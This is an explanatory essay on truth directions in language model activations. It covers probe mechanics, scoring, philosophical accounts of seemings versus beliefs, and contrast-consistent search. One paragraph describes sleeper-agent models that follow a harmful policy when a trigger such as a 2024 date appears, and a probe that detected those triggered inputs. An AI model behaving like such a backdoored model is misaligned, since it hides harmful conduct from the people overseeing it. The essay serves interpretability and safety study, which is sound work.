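# Whether truth directions in language models encode seemings, beliefs or correlates of truth

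## What is a truth direction, and what might it encode?

A truth direction is a direction in a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) along which true statements separate from false ones. Suppose a model processes the sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada" without being asked whether it is true and without writing a reply. A researcher feeds some of the resulting activations to a probe, a small classifier, which labels the sentence false.

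Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran experiments of this kind in *The Geometry of Truth*, using models of the LLaMA-2 family and short statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. In the probing runs, they presented each statement alone, without examples or instructions, to avoid priming the model to consider whether it was true. In the larger models, the probes separated true statements from false ones well, but it is much less clear what they detected. The label "false" might reflect how the statement appears to the model, what the model believes, or only some property that false statements tend to have.

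### From a sentence to a list of numbers

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The Chicago sentence comes to about eight, and the last of them is the full stop. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer does its work in two steps: an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network transforms the list at each token separately. Both steps add their output to the existing list instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write this as a running sum. For one token, and leaving out some rescaling:

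$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the list the token starts with, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are what layer $k$'s attention step and small network add. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is called an activation.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so eight tokens produce about a million numbers. A truth probe usually uses only the activation at the final token in a chosen layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) explain in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that researchers choose the final token because attention in these models runs only backwards, so no other position can draw on the whole sentence. For example, the activation at "Chicago" cannot depend on whether the next words put the city in Canada or in the United States.

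### One reading, worked by hand

A concept may lie along a direction in the residual stream. In practice, a direction is a fixed list of weights, one for each of the 4,096 numbers in an activation. To measure how far an activation lies along the direction, we multiply each number by its weight and add the results. We have no reason to expect a single number to encode truth, because no operation in the residual stream singles out any one of them.

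A linear probe is little more than this weighted sum. Poulis and colleagues subtract the average activation of the training statements, $\mu$, take the weighted sum, and pass it through the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ until $p$ is near 1 for statements people have labelled true and near 0 for those labelled false. The language model itself does not change. The final list of weights $w$ is the truth direction at that layer.

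Take a toy model whose activations have three numbers instead of 4,096. Let the weights be (0.5, −1, 2) and the average activation (1, 0, 1). The Chicago sentence leaves the activation (3, 1, 0) at its full stop. Subtracting the average gives (2, 1, −1), and the weighted sum is

$$0.5 \times 2 + (-1) \times 1 + 2 \times (-1) = -2$$

That −2 is the statement's reading. The sigmoid turns it into about 0.12, which is the probe's probability that the statement is true. If "The city of Toronto is in Canada" produces the activations (3, 0, 2), the same steps give a reading of 3 and a probability of about 0.95.

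Other methods, such as mass-mean probing and contrast-consistent search, also produce a list of weights like $w$, and the reading is computed in the same way. A mass-mean probe subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average activation for true ones. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction without using labels.

The success of such a crude instrument is an empirical finding. Its use assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that directions are effective basic units for representing concepts. The strong form of the hypothesis covers all concepts, and the weak form covers only some. Barez and colleagues cite counterexamples to the strong form and conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

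### Scoring a probe

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of statements that the probe labels correctly. Accuracy depends on the threshold between "true" and "false". Suppose two true statements get readings of 5 and 4, and two false ones get 2 and 1. With the threshold at zero, the probe labels all four true and its accuracy is 50 per cent, even though both true statements have higher readings than both false ones.

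For that reason many papers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one. It is 1 in the example, and random guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 is more informative than 0.5, because it means that the probe separates the statements almost perfectly but the wrong way round. Poulis and colleagues found this in layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". The probes scored close to 1 on new sentences of the same form but close to 0 on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", so what they had found in those layers was not truth.

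Even a high probe score has to be compared with a baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, computed how well a classifier can do from the wording alone, by counting short runs of letters and words. On most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets this baseline was near chance. On the two that compare numbers ("x is larger than y") it reached 0.97 to 0.99, so a high score from a probe trained and tested on those statements is almost no evidence about the model. Training a probe on one dataset and testing it on another is more informative. When Garg trained the wording classifier on the number comparisons and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it scored 0.49, while the published probes scored 0.97 on the same transfer, closing 94 per cent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. So the activations carry information beyond the wording, at least for these simple statements.

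### Where the direction comes from

Developers train a base model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Most then post-train it, for instance on sample dialogues and on human ratings of its answers, until it behaves as an assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions and found evidence that truth directions do not come from this later stage, in which people reward correct answers. The truthfulness direction was highly similar in the two versions, and a direction taken from one still worked for interventions on the other. The refusal direction differed between the versions and transferred poorly.

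In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that language models learn to separate true statements from false ones because each kind tends to occur near others of its kind. Most statements in an encyclopedia article are true, for example, while a page of crank history contains many false ones. A model that detects which sort of text it is processing will predict the next words better. The researchers trained a single-layer transformer on data with this pattern. It memorised individual facts within a few steps. Much later it came to separate true statements from false ones along a line, and its prediction error dropped. They also report experiments with ordinary pretrained models that fit the pattern. This is one possible explanation of how truth directions form, though it has been shown from end to end only in a toy setting.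 It doesn't settle what the directions encode, since many different distinctions could improve prediction.

### Three candidate answers

A high reading for a statement, such as the one that Toronto is in Canada, may mark a seeming, a belief or a correlate of truth. If it marks a seeming, the proposition appears true to the system, whether or not the system accepts it. If it marks a belief, the system takes the proposition to be true and can use it in inference and action. If it marks a correlate, the text has a feature that tends to accompany truth in the data but is not truth itself, such as being likely text or being widely accepted.

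People's seemings and beliefs usually agree, but they can differ, as in the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines are equally long, but the one with fins that splay outwards at its ends looks longer than the one with arrowheads. Somebody who has just measured both with a ruler knows that they are equal, and would act on that if she had to cut a piece of wood to the length of either, yet the one line still looks longer to her. Before she measured the lines, an instrument that tracked how things seem to her could have given the same readings as one that tracked her beliefs. Afterwards, the first would register "longer" and the second "equal".

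Most of the evidence on truth directions comes from statements that can't show whether the directions encode seemings, beliefs or correlates of truth. "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is false, improbable as text, and rejected by nearly everyone. If anything appears true or false to a language model, this sentence presumably appears false, and if the model has beliefs, it presumably disbelieves it. A truth direction should therefore give the sentence a low reading whichever of the three it encodes. Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose simple, uncontroversial statements to separate the study of representation from the question of what the models know. They accept that, as a result, their findings cannot distinguish truth from closely related properties such as "commonly believed".

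### Why decoding settles so little

Something can carry information without having beliefs. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the standard philosophical examples: smoke carries information about fire, and thermometers carry information about temperature. We can read the temperature off a thermometer very accurately, but nobody concludes that the thermometer believes it is warm. Similarly, a probe that reads truth off an activation has so far shown only that the activation carries information about truth.

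In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the difficulty to how the method works. Researchers first train the model on its own task, then separately train the probe on stored activations, without involving that task. A good score shows that the information is in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The information may not even be the kind that the label suggests. In an example from *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a probe that seems to find grammatical categories may be identifying the word, from which the category follows.

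An experiment with "sleeper agent" models shows the same problem. These models behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, such as a date in 2024, and then follow a harmful policy. Barez and colleagues recount that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) paired the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answers "yes" and "no", and used the difference between the two sets of activations as a detector. It picked out triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that triggered and untriggered activations lie so far apart that a great many directions would separate them, so the detector may have succeeded without finding any judgment by the model that it was doing something dangerous.

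A network can also contain information that it does not use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image-processing transformers that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the tokens that cover the objects, but swapping those activations for others no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, swaps did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. A weak probe score therefore does not show that an activation has no effect on the model's answer.

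Testing whether a model uses a direction requires intervening on its activations. Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and observing how its output changes. In the toy model, adding the weights (0.5, −1, 2) to the Chicago activation raises the reading from −2 to 3.25. Arithmetic guarantees such a rise for any list of weights, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will then write as if Chicago were in Canada. If the model consistently does, that is evidence that the direction influences the output.

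The opposite intervention removes the direction, so that every statement gets the same reading. Belinkov reports that when Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed grammatical properties this way, the model's predictions did not necessarily get much worse, even though probes had decoded those properties well. The model may still use these properties, since, as Barez and colleagues point out, it may have the same information elsewhere.

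Some philosophers define representation partly by use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion from Harding (2023), on which a system represents something only if it uses the information in its activations to perform its task. Most truth probes have not been tested this way, and passing would rule out only a correlate that the system doesn't use. Being likely text is also a correlate of truth, and a system that predicts text almost certainly uses it, so steering along a "likely text" direction should change outputs too. Distinguishing a correlate from a seeming or a belief requires statements where the correlate and truth differ, such as an improbable sentence that is true or a popular belief that is false. To tell a seeming from a belief, one needs a case like the ruler, where the system's considered judgement changes but the appearance, if there is one, stays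 the same.

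## How does a proposition's seeming true differ from its being believed?

Someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines believes that the lines are equal in length, yet one still looks longer to her. Philosophers disagree about what this seeming is, and Tucker, in *Seemings and Justification*, sorts their answers into three views. On the Experience View, it is an experience, separate from any belief. On the Inclination View, it is an inclination to believe that one line is longer, which her knowledge of the measurements overrides. On the Belief View, seemings are beliefs, so its defenders have to identify a belief of hers that could be the seeming, or deny that either line seems longer to her.

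Most of the debate is about intuitions. Philosophers usually use the word more narrowly than in everyday speech, where it can also mean a hunch or an experienced nurse's sense that a baby is ill. They mean the state of someone to whom a proposition seems true when she thinks it over, as opposed to when she looks at something or recalls a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) gives as examples that a square can't have five sides and that torturing a sentient being for fun is wrong. These intuitions are intellectual seemings, whereas the lines produce a perceptual one. Many philosophers also accept memory seemings. For example, Tucker believes that he ate cereal for breakfast because he seems to remember eating it.

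### Seemings as experiences

George Bealer gave an early full statement of the Experience View in his half of Bealer and Strawson's 1992 symposium, *The Incoherence of Empiricism*. He writes that when you have an intuition that A, it seems to you that A. He uses "seems" to describe a conscious episode, not to hedge, as people often do when they say "it seems the shop is shut". His example is a law of logic: if at least one of two statements is true, they can't both be false. When many people first consider it, it seems neither true nor false to them. After a moment's thought it suddenly seems obvious, though nobody has given them any new information.

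Bealer separates such episodes from other states that people call intuitions. Suppose a friend hides a coin in one hand and you have a hunch that it is in the left. When she opens her right hand to show you the coin, the hunch disappears. Seemings don't automatically disappear when we learn that they are wrong. Some things we know also don't seem true in Bealer's sense. He knows that 5³ = 125 from a teacher or from calculation, but he doesn't "just see" it, as he does the law of logic. In *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy* (1998) he went on to criticise several attempts to reduce intuitions to something more familiar.

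Michael Huemer argues in *Skepticism and the Veil of Perception* (2001) that if it seems to someone as if P, she thereby has at least some justification for believing P, unless she has reasons for doubt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism* explains that philosophers have applied this idea to moral beliefs as well as perceptual ones. According to Tooley's notes on Huemer's book, Huemer does not analyse what it is for something to seem so, but asks readers to understand the phrase so that P can seem true to a person who does not believe P. Huemer thus stipulates the distinction, and anyone who thinks that seemings are beliefs will want an argument for it.

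Bengson (2015), in *The Intellectual Given*, says more about what sort of experience a seeming might be. Many mental states have a content, such as that it is raining. Hoping that it is raining does not represent the world as rainy, but believing it does. If someone looks out of the window and sees what appears to be rain, her experience both represents the world as rainy and presents it to her that way. She has the impression that it is raining, whereas someone who merely believes it is under the impression that it is raining. Bengson calls such experiences presentations and argues that intuitions are among them.

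Bengson's best illustration is the number 1729, the smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). In his telling, the mathematician Ramanujan noticed the number on a taxi and immediately saw that it had this property. Most people who know the fact have read it somewhere. They believe the same proposition as Ramanujan, but it doesn't strike them as true when they consider it.

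Bengson prefers the term "presentation" to "seeming", partly because he thinks a person can always put a seeming into words while having it, but can't always do so with a presentation. Chudnoff (2011), in *What Intuitions Are Like*, also opposes what he calls doxastic views, on which an intuition is a belief, the acquisition of one, or a disposition to have one.

### The lines and the axiom

The main argument for separating seemings from beliefs is that a proposition can seem true to someone who doesn't believe it. When two equal lines look unequal, a person who has measured them doesn't believe that one is longer, but it still seems to her that one is.

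One might reply that vision is a special case. The eyes and the early visual system do much of their work without consulting what a person knows, so it is no surprise that a drawing goes on looking the same. Bealer therefore adds a case with nothing to look at, the naive comprehension axiom of set theory. It says that for any condition $\varphi$ there is a set $y$ that contains exactly the things that meet the condition:

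$$\exists y\,\forall x\,\big(x \in y \leftrightarrow \varphi(x)\big)$$

This sounds like a truism. For the condition "is a teacup", there is the set of all teacups. Now take the condition "is not a member of itself". The set of teacups meets it, because a set of teacups is not a teacup. If the axiom is true, there must be a set $R$ that contains everything that is not a member of itself, and nothing else. Bertrand Russell asked whether $R$ is a member of itself. Putting $R$ in place of $x$ gives

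$$R \in R \leftrightarrow R \notin R$$

If $R$ is a member of itself, it fails the condition for membership and so is not a member. If it is not a member of itself, it meets the condition and so is one. Either way we get a contradiction, so there is no such set and the axiom is false.

Bealer knows this proof and does not believe the axiom, but he reports that it still seems true to him. He says the same elsewhere about the naive schema for truth (roughly, that the sentence "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for every other sentence), which the liar paradox refutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a paradox as a set of propositions that each seem true but cannot all be true, and says that a person who has worked out which one to reject often finds that it still seems true.

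Belief without seeming is at least as common. Bealer believes many theorems because he has seen the proofs, though they seem to him neither true nor false. So a person can have either one without the other.

Bengson also argues that a seeming can explain a belief, which it could not do if it were that same belief. In Edmund Gettier's example, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and by chance he too has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and well supported, but most philosophers judge that it is not knowledge. A reader who agrees might explain that it just strikes her that Smith doesn't know. Her answer seems informative, but if its striking her that way were the same as her believing it, she would be saying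 that she believes it because she believes it.

### Could the seeming be a belief after all?

David Lewis thought that intuitions are "simply opinions". As a definition, this makes every belief an intuition, including the belief that one is hungry. Later definitions include only beliefs that a person forms without consciously inferring them from others or, in Kirk Ludwig's version, solely through her competence with the concepts involved. These restrictions would explain why theorems that we learn from proofs don't count as intuitions. But they don't explain how someone who has followed Russell's proof can still find the comprehension axiom intuitive, because she doesn't believe it.

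A defender of the Belief View might say that someone who has seen the proof still believes the axiom a little. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux (2009), in *Intuitions Are Inclinations to Believe*, offer a test for this, although they reject the Experience View too. One can coherently say "I find P intuitive, though I place no credence in it", but not "I suspect that P, though I place no credence in it", because to suspect something is to think it has some chance of being true. The test concerns what we can coherently say, so it can't show that anyone's credence in the axiom has fallen to zero. A careful person might keep a tiny doubt about any proof, but that doubt would poorly explain how obvious the axiom seems. Bengson points out that a proposition can strike someone vividly as true when she has little or no confidence in it.

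The person might instead have two contradictory beliefs, stored separately and used on different occasions. This possibility is harder to dismiss, because fragmented belief is familiar from daily life. A man whose office has moved to the third floor may tell a visitor so and then press the lift button for the second. The woman who measured the lines may likewise have one belief that they differ and another that they are equal. The simple argument from illusions assumes that she does not. *Believing in Perceiving* describes how many recent theorists of perception rejected the older view that experience contains beliefs and held that it contains perceptual seemings instead, partly to avoid the problem of known illusions.

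Fragmentation fits the man in the lift because his old belief sends him to the wrong floor. The woman need not act on the illusion at all, and if the supposed belief never affects her inferences or actions, it is hard to see why we should call it a belief. We would also think the man confused if he sincerely asserted both things, but nobody thinks a person irrational for seeing the Müller-Lyer illusion. Paradoxes weaken the reply further. A student may suspend judgement about every proposition in a paradox while each still seems true to her, and a defender of the Belief View would have to say that she secretly believes them all. Even so, fragmentation remains a possible explanation wherever the supposed second belief does guide some behaviour, such as a quick answer that conflicts with a considered one.

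Nimtz (2010) takes a position between the Belief and Inclination Views, holding that an intuition is either a belief or an inclination to believe. The intuition that the axiom is true can then be a belief for the beginner and an inclination for the logician. This fits the cases, but it means that the student's intuition becomes a different kind of state when she reads Russell's proof, even if the axiom seems just as it did before.

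### A suppressed inclination

Peter van Inwagen suggested that some intuitions are tendencies that make a belief attractive to us without leading us to accept it. This allows for intuition without belief, but not every disposition to believe is an intuition. For example, I am disposed to believe that there is a dog nearby if I turn round and see one. Ernest Sosa (1998) therefore counted as intuitions only dispositions to believe a proposition merely on the basis of understanding it.

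Bealer objected that intuitions can't be dispositions to believe, because the disposition persists when the intuition is absent. The comprehension axiom may seem true to a student in a seminar. When she is driving home and not thinking about sets, it no longer seems true to her, but she is still disposed to believe it if she considers it. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux reply that we say things like "Gettier has the intuition that Smith doesn't know" without meaning that he is thinking about Smith now. They compare supposing that intuitions exist only while we attend to them to supposing that the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever we look. Bengson agrees that people talk this way, but thinks there is also a conscious state, which a sleeping or distracted person lacks, and that this is the state a theory needs to explain.

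The axiom raises a more serious problem for the Inclination View, because a logician may say that she has no inclination to believe it. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux answer by distinguishing competitive from net inclinations. Someone on a diet may have competitive inclinations to eat a slice of cake and to keep to the diet. Her net inclination is whichever one prevails. On this account, the logician has a competitive inclination to believe the axiom and a much stronger one, due to Russell's proof, to believe that it is false. When she says that she isn't inclined to believe it, she is reporting her net inclination.

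Bengson replies that a seeming can remain after the felt inclination to agree has gone. He describes a professor who is convinced that everything about the mind is physical. Her theory implies that zombies, which are physically identical to conscious beings but have no consciousness, are impossible. When she considers the matter, it still seems to her that there could be such creatures. But she is so confident in her theory, and so distrustful of her intuitions on this subject, that she no longer feels any inclination to agree.

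Bengson also describes the reverse case, in which a scientist reads decisive evidence against his own theory. The theory no longer strikes him as true, but he still feels drawn to it because he badly wants it to be right. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux can accept this case, since they claim only that every intuition is an inclination, which allows for inclinations that aren't intuitions.

They can also answer the first case by saying that the professor may have an inclination she doesn't feel. Bengson grants that this is possible, but responds that the seeming he is describing is conscious, so it can't be identical to an unconscious inclination. This argument works only if seemings must be conscious. Otherwise, the professor's case doesn't rule out an inclination that her convictions suppress.

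Werner (2014), in *Seemings: Still Dispositions to Believe*, defends the Inclination View by appealing to masked and finkish dispositions. A glass wrapped in thick padding is still fragile, but the padding masks its fragility by keeping it from breaking when dropped. Turyn, in *On dispositional masks*, gives the example of a person who is disposed to make coffee on waking in the morning, even on days when he sleeps past noon. Russell's proof might similarly mask an intact disposition to believe the axiom. A finkish disposition is one that disappears when the conditions that would trigger it arise. Both ideas show that she could be disposed to believe the axiom even if she never comes to believe it when she thinks about it. They do less to explain why the axiom should seem any particular way to her, and Werner lists among the objections he has to meet that seemings have a distinctive phenomenology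 which dispositions to believe apparently lack.

Earlenbaugh and Molyneux also argue directly that an intuition can't occur without an inclination to believe. They think nobody could find a proposition intuitive without being inclined either to believe it or to resist it. The Experience View can explain this too. If seemings normally cause inclinations to believe, and only a contrary inclination can suppress that effect, then anyone who has an intuition will have at least one of these inclinations. An opposing conviction may still remove the inclination to believe and leave the seeming, as it does in someone like the professor.

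### Does anybody need the category?

Timothy Williamson, in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), reports that when he thinks about Gettier's case he finds a conscious inclination to believe that Smith doesn't know, and no intellectual seeming beyond it. He also notes that philosophers use "counterintuitive" very freely. They call a theory counterintuitive if it implies that there are no mountains, yet on the stricter accounts nobody has an intuition that there are mountains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, in defense of those accounts, that calling such a theory counterintuitive may just mean that we have extremely good grounds for rejecting it. Defenders of seemings also have to explain why a competent philosopher looks for one in himself and fails to find it. Some of them have carefully described what to look for, but it is hard to see how either side could prove the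 other wrong by describing its own experience.

Andow (2021) lists Herman Cappelen, along with Earlenbaugh and Molyneux, among those who deny that philosophers use intuitions as evidence. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux argue that we don't treat other people's intuitions as we treat their perceptual reports. If you tell me that you saw rain, I will usually take an umbrella, but if you tell me that you have an intuition about knowledge, I won't change my view of knowledge because of it. In their view, intuitions persuade only because an audience that shares the inclination will grant the premise. Andow replies that some features of philosophical practice are easier to explain if philosophers do use intuitions as evidence.

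If Cappelen is right, philosophers have one less reason to want a theory of seemings, but propositions could still seem true to people. The person with the ruler is in some state that her belief doesn't account for, whether or not anyone cites that state in an argument.

### Four marks of a seeming

The rival accounts agree on much about how seemings behave. This helps with language models, because researchers can test a model's behaviour and internal effects even if they can't rely on its self-reports.

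A proposition can still seem true to someone who believes it is false. The Experience and Inclination Views both allow this, but the Belief View can allow it only if the person also holds a second, conflicting belief. Bealer claims only that contrary knowledge does not automatically displace a seeming. A logician might eventually train herself to stop finding the comprehension axiom obvious. So if an appearance fades in one case, that is weak evidence that it was never a seeming.

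Seemings also arise without explicit inference. Bengson says that a person doesn't consciously form a presentation on the basis of her other mental states. He allows that much unconscious processing may come first, so the many layers of computation behind a probe's reading don't rule out a seeming. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux are less strict, because they count the conclusion of a proof as intuitive if the person finds it so. This criterion is easy for a language model to meet, because when it processes a single sentence and writes out no reasoning, every feature in its activations arises without explicit inference, including the length of the sentence.

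Seemings come in degrees. Lasonen-Aarnio describes them as having more or less force and vivacity, and an inclination can be stronger or weaker. Bengson gives examples in which clarity varies: a proposition may strike someone hazily when she is rushed and vividly when she has time to think. A reading along a truth direction also comes in degrees, since it is a number, but so does a reading along a random direction. The size of the reading is informative only if it correlates with something else, such as how readily the model agrees with the statement.

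Finally, a seeming inclines a person to assent. On the Inclination View it is that inclination, and on the Experience View it usually produces one. In *Seemings*, Tolhurst (1998) treats the inclination as essential and distinguishes seemings from mere appearances, in which things look a certain way without inclining anyone to believe that they are that way. By his standard, one of the measured lines seems longer only if the drawing still inclines the viewer to believe that it is. Bengson thinks that a presentation also makes the belief appear reasonable to the person, which a craving to believe would not do.

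So the first and last marks, persistence and a pull towards assent, are the informative ones for a truth direction, but they are not enough to identify a seeming. A probe reading that reflects how likely the sentence is to appear in text could also persist after the model has rejected the statement, and could push the model towards repeating it.

The accounts differ on whether these states must be conscious. For Bealer, Bengson and Lasonen-Aarnio, a seeming is a conscious state. Williamson's inclination to believe is also conscious, as is the attraction to assent that Sosa (2007) later identified with seemings. Sosa's earlier disposition need not be conscious, and Earlenbaugh and Molyneux deny that intuitions are always present to the mind. Lewis's opinions need not be conscious either, since people keep most of their opinions while asleep.

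Bengson illustrates why this matters with a case modelled on blindsight, a condition in which people answer questions about objects correctly although they have no visual experience of them. He imagines someone who reliably answers that identity is transitive (if *a* is *b*, and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*), though the claim seems neither true nor false to her. She is disposed to give the right answers, but she has no intuition. A language model could show all four marks and still be in her position. But Bengson notes that functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, would try to define presentation in those terms.

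### What the three answers predict

The predictions below extend these philosophers' accounts to truth directions, which none of them was writing about. The extension needs a broad sense of "seeming", because much of the probing data consists of facts like "Toronto is in Canada", and Earlenbaugh and Molyneux give "Katmandu is in Nepal" as an example of a proposition on which intuition has no bearing. If such sentences seem true to people, they do so more in the way an apparent memory does than in the way a law of logic does.

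| Test | The direction encodes a seeming | The direction encodes a belief | The direction encodes a correlate, such as likely text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model judges a plain truth and a plain falsehood correctly | High reading for the truth, low for the falsehood | The same | The same, if the truth is also the likelier text |
| A proof leads the model to reject a statement that had a high reading | The reading can stay high | The reading falls | The reading stays high unless the proof also makes the statement less likely as text |
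| The model accepts a surprising theorem only because of a proof | The reading can stay near the middle | The reading is high | The reading depends on how likely the theorem is as text |
| Two statements seem equally true to the model and it accepts both, but one is much less likely as text | Similar readings | Similar readings | Different readings |
| A researcher steers the model to raise the reading of a false statement | The model becomes readier to agree, though contrary evidence can still win | The model agrees, draws conclusions from the statement and acts on it | The model may write the statement more readily without relying on it elsewhere |

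In the second test, the proof has to come before the statement in the prompt, because text after the statement cannot change the activation at the statement's end.

The table assumes the Experience View. On the Inclination View, the second test's predictions depend on which inclination the direction encodes. A competitive inclination can stay strong after the proof, like the dieter's wish for cake, so the reading can stay high. A net inclination should fall, and its reading will then be hard to distinguish from a belief's. If the model has competing inclinations, a researcher might find two directions, one for the pull towards the statement and one for the pull against it. After the proof, the first reading would stay the same and the second would rise.

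The Inclination View also affects how to interpret a low reading. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux point out that a person may fail to find P intuitive because she has no inclination to believe it, because she is inclined not to believe it, or because she is inclined to believe that it is false. A probe trained only on true and false statements puts all three cases on one scale. A middling reading could come from a statement that seems neither true nor false, or from one that produces equal inclinations to believe it and to believe that it is false.

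The steering test changes less, but it becomes stricter. If raising the reading never makes the model more inclined to agree, even when nothing in the prompt counts against the statement, the direction can't encode an inclination to believe. On the Experience View, the same result doesn't quite rule out that the direction encodes a seeming, because seemings normally incline one to assent but don't have to.

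If seemings are beliefs, the columns for seeming and belief merge. A reading that stays high after the model has rejected the statement is then evidence that the direction encodes a correlate of truth, unless the model has two conflicting beliefs. If its beliefs are fragmented in this way, the persistent reading should guide the model in some kinds of task. For example, it might match the model's immediate answers, while the model relies on the proof when it reasons at length.

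## What does contrast-consistent search find?

Researchers usually train truth probes on statements that people have labelled true or false. Such a probe may learn people's mistakes along with their knowledge, and there are no labels for questions that nobody can answer. The model's output can't safely replace the labels, because a model trained to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to score well with human raters may make errors that the raters miss. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore tried to recover a model's knowledge from its activations, without labels or output.

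If a statement is true, its negation is false. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction in a model's activations that follows this rule. "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision", which introduced the method, describes its target as the model's internal "beliefs" or "knowledge". The paper argues that few other features of the activations would follow the rule, so a direction that does is a good candidate for the model's own view of what is true.

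### How the method works

A researcher writes out each question twice, once with each answer. "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair. One of the two texts is true, but the researcher doesn't need to know which. The model processes both, and the researcher stores the activation at the last token of each, written $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ for question $i$.

The two activations differ partly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To keep the probe from learning this difference, the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No":

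$$\tilde h_i^+ = h_i^+ - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde h_i^- = h_i^- - \mu^-$$

A linear probe of the usual form, with weights $w$ and an added constant $b$, then turns each result into a probability that the text is true:

$$p_i^+ = \sigma(w \cdot \tilde h_i^+ + b), \qquad p_i^- = \sigma(w \cdot \tilde h_i^- + b)$$

Without labels to aim at, CCS adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise the average, over all pairs, of the sum of two losses:

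$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\big]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min(p_i^+, p_i^-)^2$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the confidence loss requires at least one of the two probabilities to be near zero. A few examples show how they combine:

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
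|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To answer a question, the trained probe averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$. For the pair (0.8, 0.3) this gives 0.75, so the answer is "Yes".

The last two rows of the table show that a probe that answers every question correctly and one that answers every question wrongly can both have a loss of zero, so the loss can't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both ends and kept whichever gave the higher accuracy on the test questions. This uses a little information from the labels and means that no probe can score below 50 per cent. They also sketched a way to identify the false end without labels. If two statements land at opposite ends, one of them is false, so the statement that both are true is false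 too, and the end where that combined statement lands is the false end.

### What Burns and colleagues reported

Burns et al. tested six models from 2019 to 2021 on ten datasets covering review sentiment, article topics, inference between sentences, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. They used 1,000 examples from most datasets and about nine phrasings of the prompt for each dataset.

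CCS answered 71.2 per cent of the questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. The researchers had shifted the threshold for the models' own answers so that half of the predictions fell on each side. The averages exclude T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. When the prompt's phrasing changed, the accuracy of CCS varied about half as much as that of the models' own answers. On one model, RoBERTa, CCS was about two points less accurate than the model's own answers.

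A probe trained on one dataset often worked on others. After training only on Amazon reviews, where the two answers were "positive" and "negative", CCS averaged 71.8 per cent accuracy across the datasets. So the probe had not just learned which answer was more common in one dataset.

The researchers also tried to separate a model's knowledge from its output. They started the prompt with a list of questions and absurd answers, one of which was that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

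This result is weaker than it first appears. A list with correct answers had a similar effect, and the original list hardly affected most of the other models, so UnifiedQA may have answered badly because the prompt was odd and not because it was imitating falsehoods. The CCS result also came from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input. In the decoder, which writes the answer, CCS fell from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent, almost as far as the output did.

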